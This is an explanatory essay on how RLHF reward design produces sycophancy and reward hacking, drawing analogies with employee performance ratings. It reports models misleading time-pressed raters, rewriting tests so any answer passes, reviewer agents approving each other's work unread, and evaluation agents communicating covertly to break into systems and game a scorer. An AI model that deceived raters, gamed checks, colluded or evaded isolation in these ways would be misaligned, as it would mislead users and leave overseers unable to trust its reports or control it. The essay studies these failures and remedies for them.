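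People can't rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers usually collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A hurried person may approve a wrong answer, and the reward model may mispredict what a person would approve.

Training can make a model sycophantic if a rater scores agreeable answers slightly above accurate ones. It reinforces agreement by the same process that reinforces accuracy when accurate answers score higher. In the economic model introduced earlier, accuracy corresponds to effort (e), agreement to influence (i), and the rater's tendency to favor agreement to the ease of influence (k). The comparison holds as long as agreement raises the trained model's score, whether or not the model has motives.

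*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) comes close to measuring that weakness. The researchers added a bias towards a wrong answer to each factual question, then sampled 64 answers that agreed with the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so it favours agreement on those prompts even if correction scores higher on the rest.

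### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

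The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changing the weights can be enough to make the overall reward favor flattery. Suppose that the main signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the users' ratings add 3. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the ratings have 10%, flattery loses 0.6 points overall, but at 70% and 30% it gains 0.2. Supervisors at the bank with the balanced scorecard could also reverse a bonus decision by changing the weights.

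OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it isn't clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also failed to stop the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. That approval was poor evidence about sycophancy, because the trial, like the new training signal, partly measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the numbers are good, which gives its staff more discretion to overrule them.

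### Wrong answers that convinced people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes people worse at judging a model's work. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program.

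They trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model that imitated evaluators who had worked on this task without a time limit. The other used a reward model that imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The table shows how people's judgements changed after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

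| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and cited invented or selectively chosen evidence that people found more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests they wrote, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's passed every test the evaluators wrote.

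The programming result is weaker evidence about human raters than the other two, because no person supplied that reward. The researchers had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The evaluators also had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), and raters with more time would presumably catch more.

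When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The model had therefore learned to mislead from the faulty ratings, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the study is now two years old. Much of the later work replaced the human raters with other language models, which are cheap enough to score every answer. Researchers could then observe the score and the quality diverge during training, and test remedies that resemble the rules in firms.

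### Grading answers against one another

A rater who must pick the better of two answers is applying a forced distribution to a group of two. Reward models usually learn from such comparisons. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for them. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and if A leads by 1, it has a 73% chance.

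When two answers are compared, adding 3 to both scores changes nothing, so leniency cancels out, as it should under a forced distribution. A preference for one kind of answer still affects the reward model, which learns to score agreeable answers 1 point higher if they beat equally accurate but less agreeable ones 73% of the time.

Group-relative rewards extend the comparison to more answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes n answers to the same prompt, and training uses each answer's score minus the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers to a user who holds a mistaken belief. Three correct the belief and score 6, and one agrees with it and scores 8. The average is 6.5, so training pushes the model towards the agreeing answer with a strength of 1.5 and away from each of the others with a strength of 0.5.

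Subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score does not change what the model learns to do. Let R be the score of one of n answers and M the average score of the others. The group's average includes R with a weight of 1/n, so R minus that average equals (1 − 1/n)(R − M). The model writes its answers independently, so M does not depend on the answer being scored. Subtracting M therefore adds nothing to the expected update, because it pushes equally on every answer the model might have written, and the probabilities must still sum to one. The expected update is (1 − 1/n) times what R alone would have produced. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) and *Le Critique* (2026) derive the same factor.

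When an answer's reward is its score minus the average score of its group, the incentive to raise that score is multiplied by 0.875 in a group of 8 answers and by about 0.94 in a group of 16. This weakens the pushes towards accuracy and flattery equally, so pleasing the grader is still rewarded as much relative to good work as before. Developers can restore the original strength by taking slightly larger training steps. An employee whose pay depends on the gap to the team's average has their incentive reduced by the same factor.

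Some developers remove the factor by comparing each answer only with the others, a method called leave-one-out. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, expects this to make only a modest difference. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that leave-one-out did much better than GRPO. But the two methods also differed in whether they learned from answers written by an older version of the model, so the change of baseline may not explain the result.

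GRPO usually also divides each gap by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that fits the comparison with forced distributions better. The derivation above then no longer holds exactly, because the spread depends on the answer's own score, and *Rethinking the Design* lists this among GRPO's biases. If the agreeing answer in the example had scored 6.1 instead of 8, the average would be 6.025 and the gaps 0.075 and −0.025. After the division, the agreeing answer gets 1.73 and the others −0.58 with either score. A grader's slight preference for one answer therefore has as much effect as a strong one when the other answers are tied, much as Loberg's supervisors turned small impressions into large bonuses.

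In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer medical and scientific questions, with 16 answers per prompt. A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps throughout training, the researchers tested the model on questions from a different set, and both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too much to use at every step.

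On the medical questions, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The stronger judge's score then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Strictness alone can't explain these falls, because a strict judge would have given lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues accept that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but they found that the answers had converged on a template, which fits reward hacking better.

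*AgensFlow* (2026) has a judge rank answers side by side, partly to reduce reward hacking. This could lower k, but only if the judge notices padding more easily with a plain answer next to it.

### Several judges, and strict and lenient ones

AI developers' equivalent of a calibration committee is a panel of reward models or model judges whose scores they combine. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) sets out when this works. If each of J judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the error in the average score has variance σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J). Five judges with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 0.6σ², equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and a hundred judges are equivalent to just under two.

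Training selects for high scores, so it also selects for the scoring errors that remain. When a model writes K answers and keeps the one the panel of judges scores highest, that score exceeds the answer's true worth by at most √(2v log K) on average, apart from any fixed bias on the prompt. Here v measures the spread of the panel's error, and the bound assumes that very large errors are rare. Going from 4 answers to 16 raises this limit by 41%. Using five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers it by only 23% compared with one judge.

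Disagreement within the panel can reveal errors that only some judges make, but not an error they all share. If three judges each give an agreeable answer 8, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 6 and all three overrate it by 2. The calibration committee that saw one team averaging above another had the same problem and also needed outside evidence. Afrin and Shihab add that one stronger judge isn't enough, because its own mistakes would look just like an error shared by the panel. They suggest two checks of different kinds, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

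Experiments on panels have given mixed results. In one test by Fu and colleagues, a model trained on a single reward model's raw scores won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with its own starting version. A model trained on a reward model made by averaging the internal weights of several won 60.7%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to expect such gains, because improvement on the training reward carries over better to the true reward when the two are closer, and averaging can bring them closer.

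*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a less encouraging result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Its reward was the average verdict of four models, including the model in training. The panel's reward rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's, but after an initial improvement it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This measured fall is better evidence than a stronger judge's opinion because anyone can check the answers, though all four evaluators were fairly small models.

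Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that the way developers combine judges affects how well the trained model performs. They trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics under each of five judges, and its score on a medical test ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. Averaging Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.307, between the scores from each judge alone. The researchers then ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most, by assigning them the group's average reward, and the score rose to 0.347. The equivalent in a firm would be to give the team's average rating to anyone whose raters strongly disagree.

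They also gave more weight to confident judges, setting each judge's weight to 1/(1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 gets a weight of 1. One that is split evenly between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1, so it gets a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, where a plain average would give 3.5. With both techniques, the score reached 0.364.

That figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini graded the medical test and was also one of the two judges in the pair to which Liu and colleagues could apply the confidence weights. On a science test with objectively correct answers, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference of less than one question in a hundred.

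The judges also shared at least one weakness, a preference for longer answers. Training made answers at least 80% longer under each of the four judges with reported answer lengths. Before training, 4.2% of answers reached 4,000 characters. Afterwards, 42.9% did under GPT-4o-mini and 97% under gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A panel of these judges would probably also favor longer answers. Under GPT-4o-mini, a direct penalty for length cut the share of very long answers to 0.2%, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

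Developers can also correct for strict and lenient raters, as calibration committees try to do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, for both human and model raters. The log of the odds that a rater chooses the higher of two neighbouring ratings is θ − ρ − δ − τ, where θ is the quality of the work, ρ is now the rater's severity, δ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τ is the difficulty of moving from the lower rating to the higher one. If θ − δ − τ is 1, a rater of severity 0 chooses the higher rating 73% of the time, and a rater of severity 1 does so half the time. Estimating each rater's severity lets a researcher remove these differences from the estimate of quality.

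*PEBS* (2026) applies a similar idea when training reward models. Annotators use a scale from 0 to 100 in different ways, and a reward model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who matches none of them. The method estimates a correction for each annotator and pulls uncertain estimates towards the group.

These corrections remove a rater's general strictness but not a preference for flattery, which raises the scores of some answers more than others. When one rater compares all the answers to a prompt, the rater's strictness affects them equally and cancels out, so the corrections matter most when different raters score different answers.

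### Capped rewards and limits on change

Pay compression has two close counterparts in training. Developers can limit the reward for a high score, or they can penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

Fu and colleagues tried capping scores at 5. They also tried a smoother limit, 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))), where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the starting model. The result is the probability, under the reward model, that the new answer is preferred to the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. Going from 0 to 1 point above the reference raises the reward by 0.23, while going from 4 to 5 points above raises it by 0.01.

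They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared Gemma2-2B's answers from before and after this training. The win rates in the table are adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model | Average length of an answer |
|---|---|---|
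| Starting model, for comparison | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running average | 0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running lowest and highest values | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Smooth limit | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The clipped reward did as badly as the raw one, probably because its ceiling was set above a running average and so rose as the scores inflated. A firm that capped bonuses at a fixed margin above last year's average would have the same problem. The simple cap at 5 is fixed, and in a separate test it improved the win rate while lowering the reward model's score.

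In the economic model, compressing pay reduces effort and influence in the same proportion, so a cap shouldn't help quality this much. But the model assumes that k is constant, so that influence is no easier at high scores than at low ones. Fu and colleagues found that high scores are more prone to reward hacking, which means that influence gets easier as the score climbs. Equal pay at work flattens the whole scale, whereas a limit that flattens only the top therefore removes mostly influence.

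The smooth limit had a smaller effect under GRPO than under PPO. The researchers attribute this to PPO's critic, a second network that predicts scores and becomes unstable when rewards are extreme. GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division by the group's spread may also undo much of the limit. For two answers that score 4 and 5 points above the reference, the limited rewards are 0.982 and 0.993. After the division they become −1 and +1, the same values the raw scores would have given.

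A penalty for moving away from the starting model, by contrast, has the model maximize its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its answers have drifted from the starting model's. The optimal probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescaled. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, its relative odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5. So 1/β corresponds to incentive strength, b. The penalty weakens the incentive to earn points by accuracy and by flattery alike.

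In Fu's experiments, raising the penalty weight β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate. According to work by Kwa and colleagues that Fu cites, the penalty can fail when the reward model occasionally gives enormous undeserved scores, because the model being trained can then gain a lot by producing such answers only slightly more often.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) bears out, in AI training, the economic model's prediction that a firm should pay more for a good rating when its evaluators are harder to sway. With an ordinary reward model, the trained model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. But when the reward model was further trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the trained model performed better without the penalty.

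The best penalty strength can also change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that lowering β step by step worked notably better than keeping it fixed. Periodically moving the reference point to the latest version of the model worked better still. The researchers attribute this to the model staying near answers on which the reward model had already proved reliable.

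### Graders drawn at random

A model in training isn't told who grades it, but if the same grader scores every answer, training still adapts the model to that grader's preferences, much as employees in the Chinese townships adapted to an evaluator whose identity they knew. Developers have to change graders often to get the effect of hiding the evaluator's identity.

If developers draw one of J graders at random for each prompt, an answer's expected reward is the average of the J graders' scores, so on average training pushes in the same direction as it would with a panel. The same held for the two supervisors in the townships. A random draw therefore needs only one grader's score per answer, but it protects no better than a panel against flattery that all the graders like. The equivalence is only approximate under GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards within each group.

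Picking a grader at random for each answer also adds noise. *CyclicJudge* (2026) analyses this for model evaluation, not training. If some graders are generous and others strict, random picks make the results more variable, while using each grader equally often cancels the differences. In GRPO the noise would do most harm within a group, because an answer could beat an equally good one by drawing a generous grader. Developers can avoid this by giving all the answers to one prompt to the same grader.

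Yang's remedy for reward hacking follows the same logic but randomizes the criteria instead of the graders. At each training step, it drops a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria and scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to count as "well-organized", then earns reward only some of the time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with eight billion parameters.

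| Criteria dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400 to 600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Randomly dropping criteria hardly changed the best score a model reached, but it slowed the decline afterwards. Most of the decline remained: on the scientific questions, the model lost 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria kept and 16.4 with half dropped. Smaller models also gained in most cases, though one gained nothing on the medical questions when half the criteria were dropped.

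Randomly dropping criteria works less well when the criteria overlap, just as masking works less well when evaluators share tastes. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time, so a trick that exploits them usually still earns some reward. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a block, which removes all three half of the time. This raised the stronger judge's score further.

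The experiment is still only indirect evidence about random graders, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, decided at every step whether an answer met each criterion. Any weakness in its judgement applied to whichever criteria remained. A pool of judges might fix some of this problem, to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

### Why seniority has no counterpart

A reward that ignores output, as a seniority rule does, can't train a model. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, GRPO subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves zero. Even without that subtraction, the expected update is zero, by the step that removed M in the earlier derivation. Firms adopt the rule because an employee whose behavior doesn't affect the reward can't gain by courting anyone.

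Developers who want to remove the rater's opinion from the reward have to use formulas instead. A fixed rubric sets the criteria and their weights in advance, but someone still has to decide whether an answer meets them. A model judge can make that decision cheaply, but it has biases that training can exploit. On tasks with a checkable answer, such as the result of a calculation, the reward needs no opinion at all.

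## Where the comparison between employees and trained models fails

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares training rewards to employment contracts. No employment contract covers every situation, because its drafters can't foresee everything and a court can't verify everything they do foresee. A reward function, the rule that scores whatever a model does, has gaps for much the same reasons, so designers should expect the gaps and plan around them, as economists do with contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice also applies. If a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but not for cooperating with other drivers, it may be best to reward speed less.

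Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out weaknesses in the comparison. An employee has their own goals, whereas the designer chooses the AI's goal, so the designer and the AI should in principle want the same thing. Their goals diverge when the reward differs from what the designer meant. Employees also fill gaps in their contracts. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because if they broke it they would have to pay for it, be reprimanded or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

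### Does a model respond to pay?

Some critics reject the comparison because they don't think a trained model seeks reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. In the essay's example, such a system would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The essay argues that training with methods like PPO changes a model's habits without making it seek reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A later note limits the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. GRPO is also such a method, so the argument applies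 to most of the training described earlier.

The dispute over whether models want anything matters less for lobbying than one might expect, because training can favour flattery either way. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), some of the agents came to write less and answer less accurately because the market favoured versions that did so. The researchers had never told the agents the payment rule or given them any feedback.

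The difference between employees and trained models matters more for rules that work through expectations. An employee reacts to a rule as soon as the firm announces it. Staff at the German bank began arranging customer appointments two months before the new sales figures arrived. Under policy-gradient training, a model changes only after something has scored its answers. The developer therefore avoids what Milgrom and Roberts saw as the manager's main difficulty, making a believable promise. But a penalty that is never imposed can still deter an employee, while it has no effect on a model unless it occurs in training. This contrast may weaken as models improve, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes them as able to reason about their own evaluation.

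*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) applies the economics of delegation to long-lived AI assistants. It sensibly claims only that their behaviour responds to incentives, and explicitly does not claim that an assistant wants a secure position or feels loyalty. Its test with real models was small, with 60 tasks, two models and no payments.

### What effort costs

Economic models of employment, including the earlier one, usually assume that acting takes effort the worker would rather avoid, which limits both work and lobbying. A language model doesn't tire. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) instead gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity to divide between useful work and raising a proxy score. This assumption fits an agent that spends hours on a software project better than it fits a chatbot's answer, because a flattering opening sentence takes almost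 no capacity away from the rest of the answer.

The KL penalty is the main limit on how far a model exploits its grader during training. Suppose the grader scores a plain answer 7.0 and a flattering one 7.2. With a penalty weight β of 1, training multiplies the relative odds of the flattering answer by e^0.2, or 1.22. With β at 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and at 0.01 it is nearly 500 million. An employee with so little to gain would soon tire of flattering, but a model under a weak penalty ends up flattering almost every time, so a small weakness in the grader can do as much damage as a large one.

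Other differences make the designer's job easier. A model presumably isn't averse to risk, so a noisy score slows training but doesn't require weaker incentives. Developers save no money by underrating good answers, so Gibbons's worry that firms will call good work mediocre doesn't apply to them. Models also can't resign, whereas geologists at Houston Oil did.

Employees' resentment has no evident counterpart in model training, at least where a grader scores each answer separately. Rewards that seemed unfair discouraged workers in India and Sierra Leone, but a model in training normally carries no memory of how the grader treated its last answer. Forcing a grader to rank nearly equal answers can still push the model in a random direction, but without causing stress or resentment.

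### Status and rivalry

In Corgnet's first experiment, over a third of the workers on equal pay still inflated their output, possibly to impress the manager. A model would not learn to do this from a reward signal that gave no points for inflation. But models have also learned from a great deal of human writing about rivalry, and some imitate it.

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose between ways of sharing points with a rival model. In one version, the options gave the chooser and the rival 5 and 7 points, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. The second option gives the chooser one point less than the first, and the rival six less. Llama-4-Maverick was the most willing to lose points to penalize the rival, while Mistral-Small cooperated throughout. The prompts described an evaluation and mentioned whether the chooser was ahead or behind, so the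 experiment mostly shows how models behave in a contest described to them. The models also filled in psychological questionnaires about envy, but the researchers warn that models may report emotions they don't have.

Competition does more harm when several models work in the same conversation. In *The Hunger Game Debate* by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), four models debated a question over several rounds. In one condition, the researchers told them that only one could win and that the platform would remove the loser. In another, a separate model acted as a fair judge and commented on each proposal's quality after every round. The table gives the average share of correct answers or factual claims, and a model's rating of how much boasting, flattery, alarmism and personal attack the debates contained.

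| Task | Ordinary debate | One winner | One winner, fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: correct answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: hostile or boastful language | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factual accuracy | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: hostile or boastful language | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factual accuracy | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
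| Persuasive essays: hostile or boastful language | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The contest affected the models' language far more on the two tasks without a checkable answer, where a firm would have to rely on a supervisor's opinion. The fair judge restored part of the lost accuracy on those tasks but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge too early. When the judge instead favoured particular models regardless of what they wrote, flattery rose sharply. When the models voted on which of them had made the worst proposal, scapegoating increased in later rounds.

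These models were following a prompt and weren't trained on the outcome, so the experiment can't show how much training would add to this behaviour. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* cites some evidence that training does add to it. El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned agents to compete for an audience's approval, and their harmful behaviour increased.

### Agents that check each other's work

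Companies increasingly have one AI agent review another's work, much as supervisors on a calibration committee review one another's ratings. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies how such reviews break down. Two agents work together for ten episodes, and in each episode both complete a task and then accept or reject the other's result. They may accept only after reading the other's complete work log. But a log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so agents that follow the rule must always reject.

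After each verdict, the agents learn whether the work was correct, which it was 87% of the time. A verdict that matches the truth earns 10 points, so when the log is missing, accepting the work earns 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. The agents keep private notes between episodes. Among 100 agents based on one model, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the evidence. From then on, the two agents usually approved each other's work unread. The untrained model did this in 65% of episodes.

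Luo and colleagues call this collusion, but it requires no agreement between the agents. Each verdict earns points separately, so an agent gains by accepting even if its partner keeps rejecting. Supervisors who approve one another's generous ratings may have favours to return, whereas these agents had only misleading feedback. The agents also adapted through their notes, with no change to the model, so an agent with a memory can adjust to its rewards on the job much as an employee does.

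Luo and colleagues show why an extra penalty for accepting bad work is a poor way to fix the feedback. In their version, a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection loses 1, and a wrong acceptance loses 1 plus the penalty. If the other agent is right with probability p, the penalty has to exceed (4p − 2)/(1 − p) before rejecting becomes the better choice. That threshold is about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95. The penalty needed to stop agents from trusting each other blindly therefore grows as they get better at their tasks.

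Their own method bases reward on the evidence behind a verdict instead of its outcome. Accepting work without the log always loses a point, and rejecting it without the log carries no penalty. With the log, a correct verdict gains a point. After training on fewer than 200 interactions, the agents approved each other's work unread in 1% of episodes, with no detectable loss on their own tasks. A trained agent also resisted approving work unread when paired with an untrained partner. The method depends on an automatic check that the log arrived, so it would be hard to use where the evidence is a matter of opinion.

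Luo and colleagues mention a much more serious case. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation used a package repository to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Together they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organization METR found that they were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI listed reward hacking and unauthorized communication among the causes. Scoring the agents' answers one at a time would not have revealed this group attempt to influence a grader.

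### How far a trick spreads

Most workers who exaggerated to a manager in Corgnet's experiment did so only slightly, but training does not limit models to small exaggerations. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the test that checked the answer in another, and let them edit both. A model earned the reward if the test passed, and the researchers separately recorded whether the arithmetic was right.

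Two of the eight models that went through this training directly learned to cheat. The researchers then restarted the training after showing the models about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within about 100 training steps. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, nearly always by changing the test so that any answer passed. Another model, Llama3.1-8B, never learned to cheat.

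The number of attempts explains part of the contrast with the workers. Corgnet's students worked for five periods, whereas the puzzle training went through 4,000 puzzles five times, for at least 20,000 graded attempts. If a trick turns up by accident once in a thousand attempts, someone with five attempts has a 0.5% chance of finding it. In 20,000 attempts it turns up about 20 times, and the training reinforces it each time.

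But the lack of a human check probably explains part of it too. When a computer paid Corgnet's workers without checking their claims, the workers lied almost as often as the model cheated. In the puzzle files, a false pass also earned as much as a real one, and nobody checked. Employees can also plan a trick they have never tried, whereas policy-gradient training can only reinforce what a model already writes from time to time. This would fit the finding that six of the eight models stayed honest until they had seen examples.

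### Habits that outlast the grader

An employee who flatters a supervisor usually stops once that supervisor no longer has any power over decisions, but even after grading ends, a trained model continues the behavior it learned. For example, GPT-4o flattered ChatGPT's users.

The habits can also spread to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave ordinary programming exercises, with some of the tests visible, to the models trained on puzzles. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. On the puzzles Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test, but on the exercises the models copied the expected answers into their code. These increases are large, but a model labelled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial. The share would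 also rise if the models had merely become worse at solving the exercises honestly.

Jose and Stastny (2026, *Shallow Beliefs*) found that the damage can go beyond coding. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. The prompt hinted at how to do so. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it also scored higher on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to block a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a compliance violation. These scores did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

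The effect depended on how the training described the cheating. When the prompt stated that reward hacking was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same remedy. Jose and Stastny also tried instilling the idea before training, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as harmless. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, but after training its misconduct was worse than without the documents (0.37 to 0.55 on their scale across runs, against 0.25 to 0.36). Apparently, a model's stated view of a practice does not reliably predict what it learns from that practice.

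This persistence can also be useful, because a good habit from training may hold after the reward stops, whereas a firm has to keep enforcing its rules for as long as people work there. Luo's agents kept rejecting unread work in the four episodes beyond the longest interaction they had trained on, even though the feedback still contradicted them.

### What graders know

A supervisor sees an employee at work for months, but a grader usually sees one model answer to one prompt, for a few minutes, and never finds out whether the advice worked. In this respect graders are closer to the recruiters in Hoffman's study than to supervisors. Replacing a grader's opinion with a fixed rule should therefore lose less than replacing a supervisor's, if the rule measures the right thing.

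That condition often fails, since developers turn to graders mainly where no good rule exists. They can instead give the grader more information, as Luo's method did by requiring the work log. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a broader remedy, based on the idea of selling a business to the person who runs it. An owner cares about everything that affects the profit. Similarly, a system that tags photographs on a social network could earn reward for the network's growth and advertising income and lose it for bad publicity. Broad results are harder to fake than a single score, but they are slow to arrive and hard to trace to one answer. They may also reward flattery if it keeps people using the product, as OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests.

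### Trying a rule before adopting it

Companies tend to change a rating system for everyone at once, but a developer can train the same starting model several times, changing one rule each time. Graders are also easy to examine, because a second grader can mark the same answers overnight, as Yang's stronger judge did during training. The developer can then replace a biased grader without a grievance procedure.

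Khalifa and colleagues used this freedom to compare remedies on the model that cheated most. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their side effects differed greatly. A strict warning in the prompt would have looked successful if they had measured only cheating, but the share of puzzles solved correctly fell to zero. With a milder warning, it settled near 40%. A penalty for cheating let honest performance recover and keep improving, and it required only a program to detect when the model had edited a file it shouldn't have. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best, with about 78% of the puzzles solved.

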